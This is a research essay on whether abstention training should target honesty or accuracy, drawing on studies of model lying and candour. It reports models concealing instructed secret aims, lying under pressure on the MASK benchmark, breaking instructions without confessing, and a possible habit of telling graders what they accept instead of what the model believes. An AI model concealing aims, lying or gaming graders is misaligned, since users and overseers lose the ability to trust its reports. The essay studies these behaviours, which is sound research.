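Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose a model gives ten responses to a question it can't answer: two lucky right answers, five wrong ones and three refusals. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each lucky guess gets an $A_i$ of 2 and every other response gets −0.5. Training therefore discourages the refusals exactly as much as the errors. If no response is right, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. In neither case does training make refusals more likely.

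With enough repetition, the model will learn the answer to that particular question and no longer have to guess. But only the habit of guessing can carry over to new questions.

Wei and colleagues measured the effect on two small open models. The table gives average results per 100 questions on four question-answering benchmarks, which the models answered without access to outside documents.

| Model | Reward in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
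|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right answers only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Errors score below refusals | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No further training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right answers only | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Errors score below refusals | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

When training rewarded only right answers, both models almost stopped declining to answer, and they gave roughly two more wrong answers for every extra right one. The rise in errors suggests that many of the new right answers were guesses, though some may reflect better recall.

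Penalising errors brought the refusals back because most guesses fail, but lucky guesses were still rewarded. With rewards of 1 for right answers, 0 for refusals and −1 for errors, the two lucky guesses in the group of ten would still get the highest value, about 1.7, compared with 0.4 for the refusals and −0.9 for the errors.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that this training favours sound reasoning even when the reward depends only on the final answer. This is plausible in mathematics, where sound reasoning reaches the right answer far more often than guessing does. It is less reassuring for obscure facts, because a model that has never learned someone's birthday can't work it out and can earn a reward only by guessing.

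### Is an unflagged guess dishonest?

Suppose the model states the guessed birthday flatly, with no sign that it is guessing. Philosophers discuss such cases in terms of norms of assertion, which are conditions that a speaker has to meet in order to state something properly. Three of the main candidates are:

- **The truth norm:** assert something only if it is true.
- **The belief norm:** assert something only if you believe it.
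- **The knowledge norm:** assert something only if you know it.

They give different verdicts on the two disputed cases, if belief requires more than a passing guess:

| Norm | Lucky guess, stated flatly | Confident false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Proper | Improper |
| Belief | Improper | Proper |
| Knowledge | Improper | Improper |

The truth norm, which *Must we know what we say?* (Weiner, 2005) defends against the knowledge norm, matches the correctness-based label. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the norm's difficulty with luck. A friend asks whether you have any pets at home. Without your knowledge, thieves have just taken your cat. By the truth norm, you should reply that you have no cat at home, although you would be lying if you said so.

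Defenders of the truth norm can use a distinction from the philosopher Keith DeRose. An assertion is primarily proper if it meets the norm, and secondarily proper if the speaker has good reason to think it does. A lucky guess is primarily proper but secondarily improper, so the speaker deserves no credit for it. This seems the right verdict on the birthday example too. But the distinction also counts against using the truth norm to label training data, because whether a model answers a new question can depend only on its evidence that the answer is true.

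The belief norm matches the belief-based label. It rules out the birthday guess if belief requires a reasonably stable answer, as in the working definition taken from Ren and colleagues. Critics think the norm is too permissive because it lets people assert anything they believe, even on a hunch.

Williamson (1996) gave the knowledge norm its best-known defence. One argument for the norm is that people often challenge an assertion by asking "How do you know?", which would be odd if speakers didn't need to know what they assert. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* adds that "I don't know" is a natural reply to a question about the world, even though the question isn't about what the speaker knows. A training label based on this norm would be "answer" only if the model was both confident and right, so it would not fully follow either the honesty target or the accuracy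 target.

*Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996) considers a lottery with 20 million tickets and one winner. Any given ticket will almost certainly lose, but it still seems wrong to declare "It's a loser" before the result is known, while "It's probably a loser" is fine. If so, high probability alone never justifies a flat assertion, and no confidence cutoff below 1 would be strict enough.

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, reject the knowledge norm because people so often assert things they don't know. In one of their examples, a game-show contestant admits to knowing only that the Seven Years' War began in the 1700s. When the host asks for a guess, the contestant replies that it started in 1760. Mandelkern and Dorst consider this answer acceptable. They think people should say what they believe, but that a belief can be little more than a best guess. If one colleague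 holds 500 of 2,000 lottery tickets and 1,500 others hold one each, they consider it fine to say that the colleague with 500 will win, although the chance is only one in four.

Those are the same odds as a random pick among four options, but that doesn't excuse a model for stating its guess as fact. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday, unlike the game-show audience, doesn't know that the answer is a guess. Mandelkern and Dorst also accept that the setting matters. If someone urgently needs to deposit a cheque, a speaker who isn't sure whether the bank is open should say "I think it's open" rather than "It's open".

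Other critics of the knowledge norm don't defend lucky guesses either. Maitra and Weatherson, in *Assertion, Knowledge and Action*, argue that people can properly say what ought to be done without knowing it. But they don't extend this to someone whose decision to buy flood insurance is right but was based on a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy. Ordinary speakers seem to reject guesses too. In experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, people judged that a hunch was not a good enough reason to assert something.

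An unflagged guess is therefore dishonest because the model says something it doesn't believe. The birthday case is worse, because a model with no information about the date should think any particular guess has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. The guess is equally dishonest whether or not it turns out to be right, but labeling a single answer by its correctness gives the two cases opposite labels.

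### Withholding a guess or hedging it

The user loses almost nothing when a model declines to make a pure guess. The user could also pick at random among four options and be right a quarter of the time, so the model's 125 lucky answers gave the user no useful information. The user loses more when the model declines questions on which it has partial knowledge. If it can rule out two of the four options on 500 questions, it will get about 250 right, twice as many as the user would by guessing at random. A belief-based label with a cutoff of 0.6 would discard those answers along with the random ones.

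Refusals can also hide solid knowledge. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examines true-or-false questions that models had declined when "Unknown" was an option, and asks them again without it. If a model knows a share $\alpha$ of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy is

$$P = \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = 2P - 1$$

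Accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across models and datasets, which implies that the models knew between 5% and 67% of the answers they had withheld. The pooled estimate was about 32%. The formula estimates how many correct answers came from knowledge rather than luck, but not which ones. It would be wrong if a model had a bias towards "true" or "false".

Making a model more cautious doesn't necessarily make it better at choosing which questions to decline. Pan, Xu and colleagues prompted five open models to decline more often in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025). All five gave fewer right answers, although a larger share of the answers they gave were right. The correlation between a model's tendency to decline a question and its tendency to get it wrong changed little on average.

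A model can still give partly informed answers if it hedges them. "It's either B or C, and I'd guess B" meets all three norms if the model has narrowed the options to those two and leans towards B. But the wording has to convey real doubt. Maitra and Weatherson argue that someone who says "I think" before a claim usually asserts the claim too, so "I think" alone may not be enough for a one-in-four guess.

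Yang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the trade-off. On search queries, the model they trained to add a confidence phrase to its answers got 49.5% right, compared with 44.3% after Multisample training. But it declined only 51% of the questions it couldn't answer, compared with 65% for the Multisample model.

The value of a hedged answer also depends on what the user will do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a host who is fairly sure that a defrosted curry contains no cheese. It may be fine to say so to a guest who mildly dislikes cheese, but not to one with a deadly allergy to lactose. "Probably not" could encourage the allergic guest to take a dangerous risk, so "I don't know" would be the better answer.

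## What each target teaches a model about honesty

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves in situations that look nothing like its training data. If developers train a model to say "I don't know" about something it firmly believes, it might become less candid about other things too. It might become more candid, but no better informed, if they instead train it to stand by its beliefs.

### Admitting mistakes

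The most direct test of this trained a model to admit mistakes, not to decline questions. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 770 short conversations with two steps:

1. The user asks a high-school-level question, and the model gives either the right answer or a wrong one that the researchers supplied.
2. The user asks whether that answer was true, and the model truthfully replies yes or no.

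In one example, the user asks for the term for cell death caused by injury or disease. The model either answers "necrosis" and then confirms that this was true, or answers "apoptosis" and then admits that this was false. GPT-4.1 could normally answer these questions, so its confirmations and admissions matched both the facts and its own beliefs.

Li and colleagues then tested the model on four much longer tasks. The instructions gave it a second aim and told it to keep that aim secret, and the researchers later asked whether it had one. Some runs had no second aim, so the honest reply was no. They scored the replies by combining precision $P$, the share of admissions that were true, with recall $R$, the share of secret aims that the model admitted:

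$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Training the model to admit plain factual errors also made it far more candid about having a secret aim. Before training, it denied having one, for an average score of 0. After training, it scored 0.98 and almost never claimed an aim it didn't have.

To find out whether this depended on truth or on belief, Li and colleagues built new training data from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. They chose questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. By the sampling measure, these are confident misconceptions. One version of the model learned to give replies that matched the truth, and another learned to give replies that matched its belief:

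| Answer in the conversation | Reply that matches the truth | Reply that matches the belief |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | "Yes, it was true" | "No, it was false" |
| The model's usual wrong answer | "No, it was false" | "Yes, it was true" |

Each version answered questions about the same recorded tasks. The untrained model scored 0.02 on a direct question about secret aims, and the version with the original training scored 0.93. Training on replies that matched the truth largely removed this improvement in candour, but using replies that matched the model's belief restored much, though not all, of it.

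This is good evidence for the belief-based position. The model became more candid after learning to make false statements that it believed than after learning to make true ones that it didn't. Lower obedience is unlikely to explain this difference. The original training cut compliance with system instructions from 72% to 61%, which could have made the trained models more likely to reveal their secrets. But Li and colleagues traced that loss to the practice in giving false answers, which both new versions had.

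In another test, Li and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the replies in the original data, and this also reduced the carry-over. In the earlier example, correctness-based labels contradict a firm belief on the same share of training questions, 100 out of 1,000. Even a modest number of such labels could therefore matter, although they would not be random like the reversed replies.

The experiment has several limits. It used one model, whose secret aims came from instructions, not from training. "No, it was false" is also a stronger claim than "I don't know", and an ordinary set of abstention labels would not contain only misconceptions. Because the untrained model almost never admitted a secret aim, the test could show whether a version had become more honest, but not whether it had become less honest. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with refusals.

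### Learning from the model's own errors

In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li changed where the wrong answers came from. They used multiple-choice questions that GPT-4.1 got right 40% to 80% of the time. One version of the model learned to admit errors that GPT-4.1 had made, and another learned to admit errors that GPT-4.1 had never made.

Training the model to admit errors it never made carried over much better than training it to admit its own. In one test, the model was instructed to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake. The version trained on errors it never made disowned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 48 percentage points. The gap was only 5 points for the version trained on its own errors, about the same as with no training.

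This fits the belief explanation, because a model presumably doesn't believe an answer it never gives. Calling that answer false then matches its belief, while calling one of its own frequent answers false may not. But a more direct test didn't support the explanation. Chaurasia and colleagues compared a version trained on errors the model made only occasionally (average probability 0.13) with one trained on errors it made often (0.65). If contradicting a belief prevents candour from carrying over, the version trained on frequent errors should have done worse, but the two did about equally well. The experiment was small, and both versions scored so far below the one trained on errors the model never made that there was little room for a difference. They still think candour carries over when a model's reports match its beliefs, but they offer this only as a hypothesis.

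Chaurasia and colleagues also found that, on factual questions GPT-4.1 can answer, the version trained on errors it never made was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the version trained on its own errors. The original method from *Spilling the Beans* led to wrong answers 43% of the time, because half of its training conversations begin with the model stating a falsehood. They conclude that this kind of training is suitable only for auditing a model, not for producing one that people will use.

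An apparent gain in honesty can also be misleading. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li applied the same training to models that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow a hidden instruction. The models often stopped following the instruction, so they had nothing to confess. This doesn't seem to explain the result in *Spilling the Beans*, where the model carried out its secret aims about as often as before.

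Training a model to report some kinds of lie honestly doesn't always carry over to other kinds. Anthropic researchers got open models to lie in 12 settings, then trained the same models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC of these reports rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

### Taking back an answer

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied when models admit a mistake without being asked. They gave models requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", to which a model might wrongly answer Hillary Clinton. They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked separately, for instance by giving Clinton's real birthplace. This meant the model had the knowledge it needed to notice the mistake.

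Each model could then continue writing after its answer. Llama-3.1-8B took back 26% of its wrong answers, and two other small models took back 11% and 13%. On questions about the children of named parents, the same models took back 15%, 3% and 1.5%, respectively. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters took back only 53% of its wrong answers on the first kind of question.

To see what the models believed at the time, Yang and Jia trained probes on right and wrong answers from three other question-answering datasets. The probes read the activations just after an answer. The probes' scores predicted whether the model would take an answer back much better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Common measures of uncertainty were almost useless for predicting whether the model would take an answer back, with an AUROC of 0.52 for token entropy and 0.53 for disagreement between samples.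 Being unsure of an answer therefore seems to be different from regarding it as wrong, and belief-based labels for abstention usually measure only uncertainty.

Yang and Jia then intervened on the belief itself:

1. At each layer of the network, they averaged the activations at the end of right answers, $h^+$, and at the end of wrong answers, $h^-$, using the other datasets.
2. They took the difference, $v = h^+ - h^-$, as the direction of belief.
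3. They added or subtracted a multiple of it at the last token of a new answer, so that the activations $h$ became $h \pm \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

Pushing the activations towards "wrong" made all three small models take back more than 70% of their answers, including right ones, while pushing towards "right" made them take back almost none. Doubts about whether probes can read beliefs apply here too, but this direction at least meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard that the model should use the representation to produce its output.

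Llama-3.1-8B failed to admit some mistakes simply because it stopped writing before checking its answer. It stopped straight after the answer 74% of the time. When the word "is" was added after the answer, forcing the model to continue, it took back 57% of its wrong answers, up from 26%. The wording of the question also affected this share, which was 46% when the question began "Can you name" and 6% when it ended "Just name one".

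Finally, Yang and Jia fine-tuned the models on correctness labels. The models learned to add "is the correct answer" after right answers and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about people's professions and birthplaces.

| Version of the model | Wrong answers taken back | Share of retractions that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26% | 90% |
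| Fine-tuned on correctness labels | 85% | 78% |
| Fine-tuned, then pushed towards "wrong" | 100% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned, then pushed towards "right" | 28% | 91% |

The belief direction from the original model still controlled the fine-tuned model. The original probes also tracked correctness better after fine-tuning, so the training seems to have changed the model's belief as well as its report. People who want to start by correcting a model's confidence hope for this result.

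In *Spilling the Beans*, by contrast, labels that matched the truth did badly. The results probably differ because the models had different knowledge. Yang and Jia's models could identify their errors when prompted in another way, so a correctness label agreed with information they already had. GPT-4.1 had answered every question in *Spilling the Beans* wrongly in all ten attempts, so a correctness label contradicted every answer it had given. This explanation is untested, and Yang and Jia measured only how well their models judged more answers of the same kind, not whether they became more honest elsewhere.

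### Scoring honesty and accuracy separately

Tests that mix honesty with accuracy can't show which of them a training method improves. Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark to keep the two apart. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact that researchers can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They score a model as follows:

1. Give it a prompt that creates a reason to lie, and record its statement $S$.
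2. Ask about the same fact three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no facts, also ask two indirect questions. If the answers agree, record them as the belief $B$.
3. Compare the statement with the belief, and the belief with the truth $T$:

$$\text{lie: } S \neq B \qquad\qquad \text{inaccurate: } B \neq T$$

The possible results include one that may look odd:

| What the model believes | What it states under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
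|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | The truth | Honest | Accurate |
| The truth | A falsehood | Lie | Accurate |
| A falsehood | The same falsehood | Honest | Inaccurate |
| A falsehood | The truth | Lie | Inaccurate |
| The truth | Nothing definite | Not a lie | Accurate |

A model that believes a falsehood but states the truth counts as lying. GPT-4.1 learned to give such replies in the version of *Spilling the Beans* that matched the truth.

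Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 27% of examples, GPT-4o lied in 45%, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63%. The more capable models generally held accurate beliefs on over 70% of the examples, but no model they tested was openly honest on more than 46%, partly because many replies were evasive. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models lie.

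Two checks suggest that the scores measure lying. Human labels matched the automatic scoring on 86% of 150 examples. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies matched the scoring 84% of the time.

A model can also become more honest without gaining new knowledge. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two older Llama models by 9 and 12 percentage points. Training that moved their activations towards those of a model prompted to be honest raised the scores by 7 and 13 points.

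However, MASK would miss both behaviours that divide the two targets. Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as one minus the share of lies, and they don't count an evasive reply as a lie. A model that falsely says "I don't know" about something it believes therefore loses no points, and a model that says it in reply to every question gets a perfect score. MASK also wouldn't penalise a model for stating a lucky guess as fact, because a model whose answers keep changing has no belief to contradict. To compare the two targets, researchers would have to check each "I don't know" against what the model believes.

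### How developers define honesty

Developers have also moved towards separating honesty from accuracy. Ren and colleagues point out that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as tests of whether a model provides accurate and factual information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, defines honesty mainly in terms of what Claude believes. Being truthful means that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". Being calibrated means that it acknowledges uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and conveys no more or less confidence than it has.

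In the two disputed cases, these definitions mostly favour the belief-based target. If Claude were sure that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen, saying "I'm not sure" would convey less confidence than it had. Stating a guessed birthday as fact would convey too much confidence, even if the date were right. But the definitions would allow a hedged guess, so Claude wouldn't have to refuse whenever its confidence was low.

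Anthropic also allows Claude to decline to share an opinion or help with a task, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about what it is doing. Deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy count as dishonest. Under these rules, a model with a firm belief could honestly say "I won't answer that" but not "I don't know." The rules cover only sincere assertions, so a model that writes a persuasive essay or plays a role on request isn't lying.

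Accuracy still matters in Anthropic's constitution, which describes honesty as partly a habit of tracking the truth and refusing to deceive oneself. Anthropic also wants Claude's uncertainty to rest on evidence and sound reasoning. This standard goes further than matching a model's words to its confidence, and is close to the view that developers should correct the confidence first.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as a formal framework for model behaviour. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the rules in the February 2025 version. "Do not lie", "express uncertainty" and avoiding factual errors are three separate items, so a model that sincerely said "hydrogen" would break the rule on factual errors but not the one on lying. Expressing uncertainty is a guideline, which carries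 less authority than the other two. OpenAI has since revised the document, so the current wording may differ.

The main difference is that Anthropic makes calibrated confidence part of honesty, while OpenAI in 2025 lists it as a separate and weaker requirement. Under either approach, an honest model can be wrong. These are goals for a finished model, and they don't show which labels either company uses to train refusals.

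### Saying what graders accept

Correctness-based labels could teach a model to predict what a grader will accept instead of reporting what it believes. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a model that answers when confident and declines when unsure matches the correctness-based label on 750. A model that could predict which of its answers would be marked correct would match all 1,000. Training therefore favours making that prediction whenever the model can. With belief-based labels, honest reporting already matches every label, so no other behaviour would match more.

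Predicting the grader's verdict is harmless if the model does it by learning more about the subject. It is a problem when the model can tell which answer the grader will accept without believing that answer is true. Suppose a model knows that a recent finding overturned a textbook answer, and it recognises a question from an old test. The correctness-based recipe trains it to say "I don't know" instead of giving the new answer, and reinforcement learning with the same answer key would reward it for giving the outdated one. Grading mistakes, such as those that Meyer and colleagues found, have the same effect.

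More capable models are probably better at predicting graders, which would make this problem worse, but they also have fewer false beliefs that the labels would contradict. It is unclear which effect is larger.

It is also unclear how far the habit would spread. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* distinguishes two things a model might learn from training on false statements. It might learn to be generally dishonest, treating its statements as deceptive, or it might learn only to give certain false replies to certain questions, without treating them as deceptive. If a model learned correctness-based refusals in the second way, its other statements might stay as honest as before. We can't tell from the experiment in *Spilling the Beans* which of these happens, because the untrained model was already hiding its secret aims almost every time.

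Yang and Jia's fine-tuning is the best evidence against the worry. Training on correctness labels changed the belief their probes measured, and the model's report still depended on that belief. If training usually works this way, a model would come to doubt its wrong answers and decline to give them sincerely. This is most plausible for errors the model knows enough to recognise. For a misconception with no warning signs, the model may have nothing to learn from except the grader's verdict.

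Developers could also reward the answer and the self-report separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method that gives a model extra reward for admitting that it cheated on a test or broke an instruction. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. A developer could use a similar method to grade an answer against the facts and a statement of doubt against the model's own confidence. But someone still has to judge whether the report is honest. If the model is rewarded only for admissions the grader can confirm, it might learn to admit only those.

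### Sincere but misinformed

A model trained on belief-based labels never has to deny what it believes, but the labels also never correct its false beliefs. In an extreme case, the belief-matched version of GPT-4.1 learned to call right answers false and its own mistakes true. It kept much of its candour, but nobody would want to use it as a source of information. This is one reason Evans and colleagues want outsiders to judge AI systems by whether their statements are true.

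The belief-based target can also preserve errors a model can correct. Every wrong answer in Yang and Jia's study contradicted the model's own answer to a separate question, yet the three small models stood by at least 74% of them. If a developer measured belief just after the answer, many of these errors would look sincere, and the label would train the model to repeat them. Ren and colleagues' broader test, which also includes related questions, would often show no consistent belief. The label would then be "I don't know", which is better than repeating the error but still hides knowledge the model has.

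Such errors are fairly easy to find. An honest but misinformed model gives the same false answer whether or not anyone is checking, so a person who knows the facts can notice it and supply the missing knowledge. A model that has learned to say what graders accept is harder to catch, because it may mislead people only on questions graders can't check. Dishonesty is therefore the more serious risk when people rely on a model to report things only it can observe, such as its own doubt. On a medical or legal question that experts can check, the falsehood of an answer may do more harm than any dishonesty behind it.

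A belief can also change for bad reasons. When Yang and Jia pushed their models' activations towards "right", the models retracted almost none of their wrong answers. Those answers were sincere by the probe's measure. Ordinary training could have a similar effect, which is the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues warn about. A developer who uses belief-based labels therefore has to check the model's beliefs against the facts and correct the false ones before labelling the questions again.
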